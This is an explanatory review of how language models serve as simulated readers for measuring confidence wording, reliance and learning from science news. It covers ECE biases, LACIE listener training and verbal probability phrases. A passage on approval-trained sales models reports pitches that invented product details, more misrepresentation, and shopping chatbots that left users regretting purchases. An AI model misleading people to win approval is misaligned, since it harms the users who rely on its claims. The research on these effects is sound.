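Even a perfect correlation would have left one important error undetected. Suppose that a writing model produces 300 paragraphs in three equal groups, and that a simulated reader always reads them as 0.1 more confident than people do:

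| Paragraphs | Share of answers that are right | People's confidence | Simulated reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The correlation between the two columns of confidences is 1, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation. But people's ECE is zero and the simulated reader's is 0.1. An evaluator who had only the simulated reader would conclude that the model overstates its confidence, even though people are perfectly calibrated after reading its paragraphs.

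A constant bias can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model leaves people 0.05 overconfident on every answer and another leaves them 0.08 underconfident, so the first has the lower ECE. Adding 0.1 to every confidence makes people appear 0.15 overconfident with the first model and only 0.02 overconfident with the second, so the second appears much better.

Such biases occur in practice. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared several language models as graders of the same answers. The scores from Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 had a correlation of 0.895, but Gemini 3 Flash's scores averaged 0.122 higher. The scores from DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 had a lower correlation, 0.820, but almost identical averages.

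The remedy is to report the average difference with its sign. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) did this for two small models, which scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, as did nine people. Llama 3 8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points and scored 23.0 points too high on average, so most of its error was in one direction and a simple correction could remove part of it. The correlation of 0.275 showed poor agreement, but not whether the scores were too high or too low. Repeating the test didn't show this either, since the model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers.

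Band and colleagues report neither an MAE nor an average difference, but their ECEs provide some indirect evidence. If Claude had consistently read the calibration-trained model's paragraphs as 0.1 more confident than people did, the ECE based on Claude's readings (0.108) would probably be further from the one based on crowdworkers' readings (0.116).

There could still be a smaller bias despite the similar ECEs. If both sets of forecasts were overconfident in every bin, the average confidence would equal accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.755 for Claude (0.647 + 0.108) and 0.717 for the crowdworkers (0.601 + 0.116). Claude would then have read the paragraphs as about 0.04 more confident than the crowdworkers did, but its accuracy figure was also almost 5 percentage points higher, so the two differences would nearly cancel in the ECE. This estimate is rough because the question samples were different.

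The two ECEs also use different numbers of bins, 20 for the simulated reader and 10 for people. Using fewer bins tends to lower the human ECE, because merging bins can hide errors. For example, if answers given with 0.72 confidence are right 82% of the time, and an equal number given with 0.78 confidence are right 68% of the time, each group has a gap of 0.10, but in a single bin the gap is zero. The smaller human sample tends to raise the human ECE. With forecasts spread evenly over the bins and answers right 70% of the time, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04 in the human bins and 0.015 in the simulated ones. These effects are larger than the 0.008 difference between the two ECEs, so that difference is too small to interpret.

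### The order of the writing models

The three writing models ranked in the same order with crowdworkers as with Claude, by both ECE and accuracy. The calibration-trained model had the lowest ECE, followed by the fine-tuned model and then the factuality-trained one. The calibration-trained model also had the highest accuracy, and the fine-tuned model had the lowest.

A ranking can be reliable even if agreement on single paragraphs is moderate, because errors that differ from paragraph to paragraph largely cancel when averaged over a thousand paragraphs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found the same pattern when people and language models rated how AI systems behave. Their ratings of individual samples correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, but the correlation improved substantially when the ratings were averaged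 for each system.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that favours one writing model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model judge scored texts written with GPT models 0.33 points above the human ratings and texts written with Claude models 0.15 points above them. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a real difference of that size could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

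In the linguistic calibration study, a bias of this kind doesn't threaten the main comparison. With crowdworkers, the factuality-trained model's ECE was more than three times the calibration-trained model's, and no plausible misreading by Claude would close that gap. The calibration-trained model's advantage over the fine-tuned model is less secure. It also appeared with crowdworkers, but the difference in ECE was only 0.047, so a difference of a few points in how Claude reads the two models' styles would matter.

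All of this applies to text that mostly gives confidence as numbers. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's confidence statements are "fairly unambiguous", such as percentages. If a writing model tended to write "probably" rather than "75%", its evaluators would need a new human study before relying on Claude's reading, even just to rank the models.

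## A simulated listener that accepts or rejects answers

In the linguistic calibration study, most confidence statements were percentages, but people also judge confidence by tone. An answer can sound confident because it is blunt or detailed, or because the writer explains how they know. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained language models to control these cues as well. They call the model that writes the answers the speaker and the simulated reader the listener. The listener only decides whether to accept an answer, rather than giving a forecast.

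A yes-or-no decision loses information, since a listener who is 67% sure and one who is 99% sure may both accept. But it is close to the decision chatbot users have to make, and people can make it without turning "I think" into a number.

### Four outcomes as training data

The speaker answered trivia questions in a sentence or two and was instructed to show how confident it was and why. The listener was Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. It was prompted to "Pretend you know nothing about the world" and to accept answers that sound confident. The listener had trouble pretending to know nothing and accepted most answers that it had produced itself, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder. In "I'm 100% sure that John Milton wrote *Paradise Lost*", the listener would see everything except Milton's name.

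The listener output a probability of accepting each answer, and any probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counted as acceptance. About half of the training answers were therefore accepted, however trusting the listener was. "Accepted" here means that an answer sounded more confident than the speaker's typical answer.

Each answer has one of four outcomes. The points below come from the instructions for the later human test, and they follow the same order of preference as the training:

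| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | +1 |

Mistral-7B wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 questions. Each answer was right or wrong, and the listener accepted or rejected it, which gives four possible outcomes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired answers to the same question that had different outcomes, and marked the better one as preferred. Four outcomes allow six kinds of pair, but accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one rank equally, which leaves five. The researchers kept 2,757 pairs of each kind, or 13,785 in total.

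The speaker learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))])

Here a is the preferred answer, b is the other answer, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. π is the probability the speaker now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as a becomes more likely relative to b. The pairs are fixed in advance, so this method doesn't need a surrogate reader to score new text during training.

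The order of preference ranks a rejected wrong answer above a rejected right one, so a fifth of the pairs train the speaker to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. A speaker that always gave absurd answers in a doubtful tone would get full marks. That speaker would do poorly under Band and colleagues' log score, which depends on the probability given to the true answer.

Training didn't make Mistral-7B less accurate on the questions it answered (59% before and 60% after). However, it declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from under 1%, although the training data contained no such refusals. The untrained model had answered 33% of those questions correctly, compared with 62% of the others, so most of the refusals replaced wrong answers, but some replaced right ones.

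### One question before and after training

One question was which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The answer is *Dangerous Minds*. Before training, Mistral-7B answered *I'm Your Woman* without hedging. After training, its answer was still wrong, but it warned the reader by writing "I think it was a Batman movie. But I'm not too sure" and adding that it had little confidence in this.

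When the model's answer is correct, training sometimes makes the wording blunter. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the untrained model answered that it believed it was December and remembered reading about it in school. The trained model answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this tone rude.

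### The test with people

The human test used 100 questions, each with one answer from Mistral-7B before training and one from after. Before training, the model had answered half of them correctly, and the sample was spread evenly over five bands of the simulated listener's scores. Five crowdworkers played a trivia game in which the answers supposedly came from a teammate. They accepted or rejected each answer, rated their confidence, and reported how well they knew the answer. Their pay didn't depend on their points.

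Workers had to get four obvious examples right to qualify, and every batch of 20 answers contained two more obvious examples as attention checks. These checks catch careless workers regardless of whether they agree with the simulated listener. Band and colleagues had removed workers based on that agreement.

In the results below, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts:

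| Listener | Speaker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Before training | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Simulated | After training | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| People | Before training | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| People | After training | 0.64 | 0.81 |

People accepted 32 of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 17 after, a 47% drop that lowered their acceptance rate for wrong answers from 76% to 41%. They accepted right answers about as often as before (31 of 37 before training and 30 of 37 after), so the drop wasn't simply due to greater caution. Before training, the model's tone had barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since they accepted its right answers only slightly more often.

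Some of these results are imprecise because there were so few answers. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% interval for the drop in accepted wrong answers is about 15 to 55 percentage points. The interval for the 15-point rise in precision is about −4 to 33 points, and recall could have fallen by as much as 20 points. The judgements came from only five people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

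The human test also left out a version of Mistral-7B that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had trained only to prefer right answers to wrong ones, ignoring the listener. With the simulated listener, that version reached a precision of 0.63, an improvement about half as large as the full method's. Without human judgments of its answers, we don't know how much of the improvement in the human test came from training against a listener.

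### Leaving out answers that people knew

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the crowdworkers already knew. This removed 21 of the questions shown with an answer from the untrained model and 22 of those shown with an answer from the trained model, leaving 79 and 78. Someone who knows that Milton wrote *Paradise Lost* will accept his name in any tone, so their decision does not reflect how the answer sounded.

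Band and colleagues had instead told their readers to ignore what they knew. That keeps all the data, but nobody can check whether a reader succeeded, and Mistral-7B evidently didn't. Excluding known answers only requires people to report honestly what they know, but it doesn't remove the effect of partial knowledge. Someone who can't name the Coolio film may be fairly sure that it wasn't about Batman.

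Exclusion also limits the result to people who don't know the answer. This is reasonable for a test of trivia answers, because people mostly ask questions when they need the answer. It would be less suitable for a text whose readers usually know something about the subject and might spot a mistake.

### Validation by transfer

Band and colleagues compared Claude's readings with those of crowdworkers on the same paragraphs. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report no such comparison, but they did check whether an improvement found with the simulated listener also appeared with people.

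An improvement can transfer from the simulated listener to people even if they disagree about individual answers. Suppose each accepts 80% of wrong answers before training and 40% after, but whether one accepts a given wrong answer is unrelated to whether the other does. They then agree on 68% of the wrong answers before training and 52% after, the rates expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is zero both times. The simulated listener still correctly predicts that training halves the share of wrong answers people accept.

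Transfer to human listeners is enough to decide whether to use the trained speaker. The human test measures the benefit directly, so it doesn't matter whether the simulated listener judged any particular answer as a person would. If the simulated listener were poor, the only loss would be a wasted training run.

Transfer to people is not enough to justify continuing to use the listener as a measuring instrument. The human test covered only Mistral-7B. Llama3-70B, a larger speaker, improved even more with the simulated listener, from a precision of 0.58 to 0.84, but no person judged its answers. It may have learned phrasings that affect the listener more than they affect people. We also can't infer from transfer which individual answers will mislead someone, or how often people will accept answers in general.

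Acceptance rates are a particular weakness of simulated listeners. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, had people play a trivia game in which they saw only the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's…". They could rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), Wang and Hu gave the same choice to language models and compared them with the published human rates. Averaged over five subjects, the rates of reliance for people and for two of the models were:

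| Wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ("I'm certain it's") | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate ("I think it's") | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak ("I'm not sure it's") | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Mistral Small had the lowest error of the models tested, but it was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human study would give an error of about 2.5 points. Moving from weak to strong wording raised reliance by 77 points among people but only 32 for Mistral Small, so a researcher who used the model to predict the benefit of better hedging would underestimate the effect by more than half.

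The larger models ordered the 15 combinations much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, but a rule that considers only whether the wording is strong, moderate or weak scores 0.94. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so newer and larger ones may do better. They also had to reconstruct which question went with which wording.

How much people rely on a model depends on more than the wording of a single answer. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 3 points. People also relied less on a moderately confident statement if the agent usually sounded certain than if it usually sounded unsure. Training like that in *LACIE* changes how often a model sounds unsure, so people who use the model for weeks may come to read its hedges differently. A simulated listener that judges one answer at a time can't detect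 such a change.

### Training for approval alone

Later researchers have trained models against simulated audiences without rewarding truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play 20 customers with different personas, who chose between pairs of sales pitches. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the winning pitches and the customers' stated reasons. The trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9% of simulated choices and 56.2% of 925 human choices. The human figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the close match is partly luck, but the improvement clearly transferred to people.

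It didn't necessarily help the customers. One trained pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A simulated or human customer who sees only the pitch can't tell that this detail was made up, and may well prefer the pitch because of it. In *LACIE*, by contrast, making a wrong answer more convincing lowers the reward.

The evidence that such training makes models less honest is mixed. Misrepresentation in this model's pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, a relative increase of 14%. In a separate test on social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with another.

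Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show more clearly how a transfer test can measure the wrong thing. They trained shopping chatbots on the preferences of a simulated customer, Llama 3.1 70B. One chatbot learned from the customer's opinion straight after the conversation. For the other, the customer first found out whether the purchase met their requirements. Liang and colleagues then tested both with 200 people:

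| Measure | Trained on immediate opinion | Trained on opinion after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If the researchers had asked people only about their immediate satisfaction, the chatbots would have seemed equally good. Researchers therefore need a human outcome that they care about for its own sake to validate a simulated listener by transfer. In *LACIE*, that outcome is the number of wrong answers people accept.

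Liang and colleagues also compared the simulated customer directly with 30 people on each of ten shopping scenarios, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could still be about 70%, and matching a majority of 16 to 14 would mean disagreeing with almost half of the people.

*PRISM-X* (2026) gives each simulated user the profile of a real participant and has it rank four chatbots, based either on conversations that people had with them or on its own. If the simulated users' rankings match people's only when based on people's conversations, their judgement is sound and the problem is how they talk to the chatbots.

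## How people and models read words such as "likely" and "possible"

Claude and the crowdworkers agreed only moderately on confidence, which may be partly because readers have to interpret a word like "likely", whereas they can copy a figure like "75%" from the page.

The table that Band and colleagues gave Claude for reading the biographies has ten phrases with a probability for each. The figures come from a study of human readers that Thomas Wallsten published in 1990. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a longer list of 115 phrases from several older studies. For Wallsten's ten phrases, the two sources give:

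| Phrase | Wallsten (1990) | Duan and colleagues' average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Doubtful | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Improbable | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Possible | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Tossup | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good chance | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Likely | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Probable | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The sources are within 0.1 of each other on eight of the phrases, but they differ by about 0.15 on "doubtful" and "possible".

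Band and colleagues let Claude extend the table to phrases not listed there. For example, the calibration-trained model's biography of the drug lord Griselda Blanco uses the hedges "I believe", "I am fairly certain" and "I am confident". None of these is in the table, so Claude had to interpret them itself. The longer list does include "confident" (0.90) and "believe" (0.67), but each figure is based on only 96 ratings.

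### How much people disagree

Individuals differ widely around these averages. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked what probability the speaker gives to the statement, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. On average over 14 phrases, the most common answer made up only 27.6% of the responses to a phrase, and two randomly chosen responses to the same phrase matched about 18% of the time.

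People's readings of "possible" vary the most. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the word meant anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 phrases from 20 studies. For most phrases, the averages varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" had "distinctly different meanings for different people".

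People are more consistent in their own interpretations of words such as "likely" than they are with each other, according to several literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019). One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, while another always takes it to mean at least 75%. If so, texts that hedge with "likely" will repeatedly mislead the same people.

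How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. Severity has a similar effect. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally prevalent. One explanation is that speakers tend to soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners correct for it. A table with one number per phrase can't capture these effects. A simulated reader that follows an instruction to ignore its background knowledge can't either, because people need that knowledge to judge how common or serious an event is.

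### One phrase, two readers

Suppose that a writing model answers 100 questions. In 60 of its paragraphs it gives its answer a 90% chance, and 54 of those answers are right. In the other 40 it calls its answer "likely", which one reader takes to mean 0.75 and another takes to mean 0.60. Both readers copy the 90%, so that bin has no gap. The "likely" bin holds 40% of the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.4 times the gap there:

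| Right answers among the 40 | ECE, reader at 0.75 | ECE, reader at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (75%) | 0 | 0.06 |
| 27 (67.5%) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 24 (60%) | 0.06 | 0 |

In the middle row the two readers have the same ECE, although the first is overconfident and the second is underconfident. To bring both ECEs to zero, the writing model would have to write a number instead of "likely", because the two ECEs add up to at least 0.06 however carefully it chooses when to use the word. The difference between the readers can also change a decision: at a break-even confidence of 0.7, the first answers and the second abstains.

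A simulated reader that took "likely" to mean 0.675, halfway between the two people's readings, would have an ECE of zero in the middle row. A model that reproduces the average human reading exactly can therefore fail to detect miscalibration that affects every reader.

Official definitions don't settle which reader is right. NATO defines "likely" as 60–90%, which covers both readers, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses 66–100%, as Teigen (2023) notes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites studies in which people's readings often didn't match the IPCC's table of definitions, and showing them the table helped only slightly. Their readings tended to be too low for high-probability phrases and too high for low-probability ones.

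### Models and people on the same sentences

Belem and colleagues gave the same sentences to ten language models from spring 2024. They scored each answer by the share of people who had chosen that number for the phrase, which is the chance that the answer matches a randomly chosen human one. They then repeated the experiment with statements that people and models could recognise as true or false. The results for some of the models were:

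| Reader | Match with people: unverifiable statements | Match with people: known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Gemini | 25.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 18.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 7.6% |

On the unverifiable statements, seven of the ten models matched people better than people matched one another, partly because the models kept giving typical answers. Always giving the most common human answer would earn the maximum score, 27.6%. The middle half of the answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B covered a range up to 13 times narrower than the middle half of people's answers.

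The better models estimated people's average reading of a phrase well. GPT-4's mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of 4.6 percentage points and Gemini's by 4.1, compared with 8.9 for an individual person. Either model is a better source than one crowdworker for a researcher who needs only the average, but a poor source for how much people's readings vary.

### Nineteen models and eleven phrases

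Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and small ones such as Llama 3 8B. They presented eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", without a surrounding sentence and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, of "the event described by the word". Each model answered ten times per phrase with only a number and ten times with a number and a short reason. They used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human benchmark.

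Taken together, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and almost exactly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other phrases higher probabilities than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

For the pairs of opposites, Petridis and colleagues report how far the two readings are from adding up to 100, as they would if "unlikely" were the mirror image of "likely". The sums are:

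| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

People's readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100 because people place "likely" closer to 50% than "unlikely". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same asymmetry in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. The models' readings add up to almost 11 points more than people's, so the models read these two words about 5 points too high on average.

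The abstract also describes a systematic upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely". There is only weak evidence that this bias is larger than the one for positive words. The difference was 2.1 points when models gave only a number, with a p-value of 0.05, and it was not significant when they also gave reasons. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive.

Asking for a reason usually made a model's answers more consistent across attempts, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it moved some small models' answers further from people's. It also exposed some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text.

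### From number to phrase and back

Petridis and colleagues also reversed the task. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stands for. A model that turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 70 would have an error of 10. They ran this test 150 times per model.

The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that returns only k different numbers must be off by at least 25/k on average, or 1.7 points if k is 15. A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25, and GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all did worse. The numbers Mistral 7B returned were statistically indistinguishable from a random shuffle. A version of Mistral 7B was also the listener in *LACIE*, but there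 it only had to separate confident-sounding answers from doubtful ones.

A small error in this test shows only that a model uses and interprets hedges consistently. Having Claude read hedges that it had taught the writing model to use had the same limitation. If a model describes 51% as "possible" and reads "possible" as 51%, its error is zero, but people who read its text will interpret the word as 37% on average.

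### Weaknesses in the human benchmarks

The 14-point gap on "possible" depends on the choice of benchmark. Mosteller and Youtz's figures are averages over studies with different populations, question formats, instructions and contexts, and none of those studies used the bare question given to the models. The human average for "possible" is 30% in Wallsten's table, 37% in Mosteller and Youtz's, 42% according to Ulmer and colleagues and 46% in Duan and colleagues' list. The models' 51% is therefore 5 to 21 points above the human average.

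An average may also be far from most people's readings. Petridis and colleagues describe human readings of "possible" as split between one group near zero and another near 50%. A model's estimate of 51% is close to the second group, while an estimate of 37% would match the benchmark average but neither group. Belem and colleagues' comparison is more trustworthy in this respect, because people and models answered the same questions about the same sentences.

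Duan and colleagues had to combine results on different scales. One source reports average probabilities, which they used directly. Another gives ranges, which they replaced with midpoints, so a range of 0.55 to 0.85 for "likely" became 0.70. In a third, people rated phrases from 1 to 7 instead of giving probabilities. Duan and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities, so a rating of 4 became 0.5.

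Duan and colleagues' comparison between people and GPT-4o lists "very likely" at 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o, and "likely" at 0.655 and 0.000. They chose the GPT-4o values to predict whether its own answers were correct, so the values reflect how reliable GPT-4o is when it writes a phrase. They are useful for deciding how far to trust GPT-4o's hedges, but they provide no evidence about how it would read someone else's. The 0.000 for "likely", for example, doesn't mean that GPT-4o reads the word as "impossible".

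### When the model has its own opinion

Belem and colleagues' second experiment tested whether readers can separate a speaker's confidence from their own. They took 30 easy trivia questions and wrote one true and one false statement for each, for example that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* and that Jackson Pollock did. The reader is told that a speaker "believes it is probable" that a statement is true. The reader then has to say how probable the speaker thinks it is, so the right answer is the same whether the statement is true or false.

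The rate of matching answers was only 0.9 points lower for a new group of 89 people than it had been for the first group on unverifiable statements. The rate fell for all ten models, by 4.3 points on average. Among the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than among people. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points.

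Nine of the ten models also showed a significant gap, between 5.9 and 17.3 points, on 400 statements from school science questions. The gap persisted when Belem and colleagues used the models' full range of likely answers instead of only the most probable one. The models date from spring 2024, so the gap may be different in current ones.

The models' own beliefs affected their answers even though the prompt explicitly specified the speaker's perspective. So an instruction to ignore background knowledge, like the one Band and colleagues used, may not be enough to prevent this.

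This distortion can raise a text's score for knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Suppose that a biography describes many claims as "possible", and half of them are true. People read the word as 0.35 for every claim. A simulated reader that recognises the true claims reads it as 0.60 for those and 0.10 for the false ones. Its average is also 0.35, so comparing averages wouldn't reveal the difference. The average log score improves from −0.74 with people to −0.31 with the simulated reader, although nothing in the text separates the true claims from the false ones. The ECE worsens from 0.15 to 0.25, because all the claims at 0.60 are true and all those at 0.10 are false.

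### Longer explanations

Longer explanations also raised users' confidence in language models' answers, whether or not the answers were more accurate. Petridis and colleagues cite this result from *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), which also found that users overestimate how accurate language models are.

The comparisons above don't show whether simulated readers share this bias, because neither study varied the length of an explanation. Belem and colleagues used single sentences, and Petridis and colleagues used isolated phrases. Petridis and colleagues also asked models to explain their own readings, but this doesn't test whether someone else's explanation would sway them.

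A researcher could test this by giving people and a simulated reader short and long versions of the same answers, with the same hedges in both. Suppose the long version raises people's confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 but leaves the simulated reader's at 0.70. If 70% of the answers are right, the simulated reader has an ECE of zero for both versions, while people have an ECE of 0.10 for the long one. Training a writing model against that simulated reader would not discourage long explanations. If the simulated reader's confidence rose with length as people's did, training would penalise the extra length.

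## Simulated readers of science news and the problem of knowing too much

A simulated reader's background knowledge can distort how it reads a hedge. It does more damage when the aim is to measure what a text taught, because a reader who already knows the answers has nothing to learn. Dominik Soós, Meng Jiang and Jian Wu had to deal with this in *KnowledgeGain*, where they score a science news article by how many more questions readers answer correctly after reading it:

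gain = accuracy after − accuracy before

They also report a normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

g = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Suppose a reader gets one of six questions right before reading and five right afterwards. The gain is 4/6, or 0.67. The reader had missed five questions and now gets four of those right, so g is 4/5, or 0.80. A reader who goes from three right to five has a gain of 0.33 but a g of 0.67.

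A language model writes the six questions from the abstract of the research paper. Two are true-or-false, two are multiple-choice questions whose answers the abstract states, and two require some inference. All six offer the answer "I do not know". This answer counts as wrong, but Soós and colleagues record it separately to distinguish an article that fills a gap in readers' knowledge from one that corrects a false belief.

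### Thirty students and three kinds of text

The first human study had 30 undergraduates in science and engineering subjects, 30 research topics and 180 questions, six per topic. Each topic had an abstract, an article from the website ScienceAlert, and a tweet or thread. Students who had read one text on a topic would already know something about it before reading another, so the researchers used a crossover design. They split the students into three groups of ten and the topics into three blocks of ten. The first group read news for the first block, abstracts for the second and tweets for the third, and the other groups rotated the order. Every student therefore read all three kinds of text, and every topic had ten readers for each kind. For each topic, students answered the six questions, read the text, and answered again without looking back.

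| Text | Right before | Right after | Gain (points) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.7% | 80.3% | 58.6 | 168 s |
| Abstract | 21.2% | 75.2% | 54.0 | 92 s |
| Tweet or thread | 21.8% | 48.6% | 26.7 | 36 s |

Readers learned significantly more from news and abstracts than from tweets. News and abstracts did not differ significantly from each other, even though the questions came from the abstracts, which gave abstracts an advantage.

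### A reader with nothing to learn

The simulated reader is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When it simply answered the questions, it got 91.6% right and never chose "I do not know". People got 35.2% right and 40.7% wrong, and chose "I do not know" for the other 24.1%.

These percentages combine answers from before and after reading. If both halves count equally, the model's 91.6% average means it got at least 83% right before reading, even if its score afterwards was perfect. Its gain could then be at most 17 points, less than the students gained from tweets, so a superb article and a useless one would receive nearly the same score.

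Some of this accuracy comes from facts the model learned in training, and some from clues in the answer options. One question in the later human study is why cratons, the old and stable cores of continents, rose above sea level. The correct answer describes magma building thick crust and buoyant "keels" in the mantle below. A model trained on some geology can choose this answer without the article.

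Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, called the problem of simulated people knowing too much the hyper-accuracy distortion. Most of their simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium, 660 °C. Earlier GPT models did not show the distortion, so Aher and colleagues suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful. Giving the model more information about the person it is simulating doesn't seem to fix the problem. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins that could draw on a real person's answers to cognitive tests, and the twins still tended to have perfect knowledge. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), surveys and interviews had no measurable effect on a related distortion, the tendency to behave more rationally than people do, though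 they reduced the others by 46% to 64%.

Giving the model a detailed list of what the simulated person doesn't know does not reliably solve the problem either. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations between teachers and simulated pupils who were supposed to keep certain misconceptions. They replayed moments at which a pupil had shown too much competence. In a subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat showed too much competence again in 62% of replays when given only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the preceding conversation. More capable models generally did this less often, but extra reasoning effort did not reliably help.

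### Four repairs

Soós and colleagues added four repairs one after another. The last column below gives the percentage of simulated answers that would have to change category for the totals to match people's.

| Simulated reader | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" | Answers to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 56.4% |
| + personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 55.0% |
| + memory trace | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 42.4% |
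| + "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 32.2% |
| + stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | |

The researchers inferred five types of reader from the students' answers and used them as personas. Eight of the 30 students were "heavy abstainers", for example, and four were "overconfident misreaders". The prompt for overconfident misreaders instructs the model to swap a detail, such as the direction of an effect. The simulated readers include each type in the same proportion as the students. Adding the personas alone changed very little, but this was not an entirely fair test, because the heavy abstainer's prompt instructs the model to choose "I do not know" unless the answer is obvious, and the researchers added that explicit option only in the third repair.

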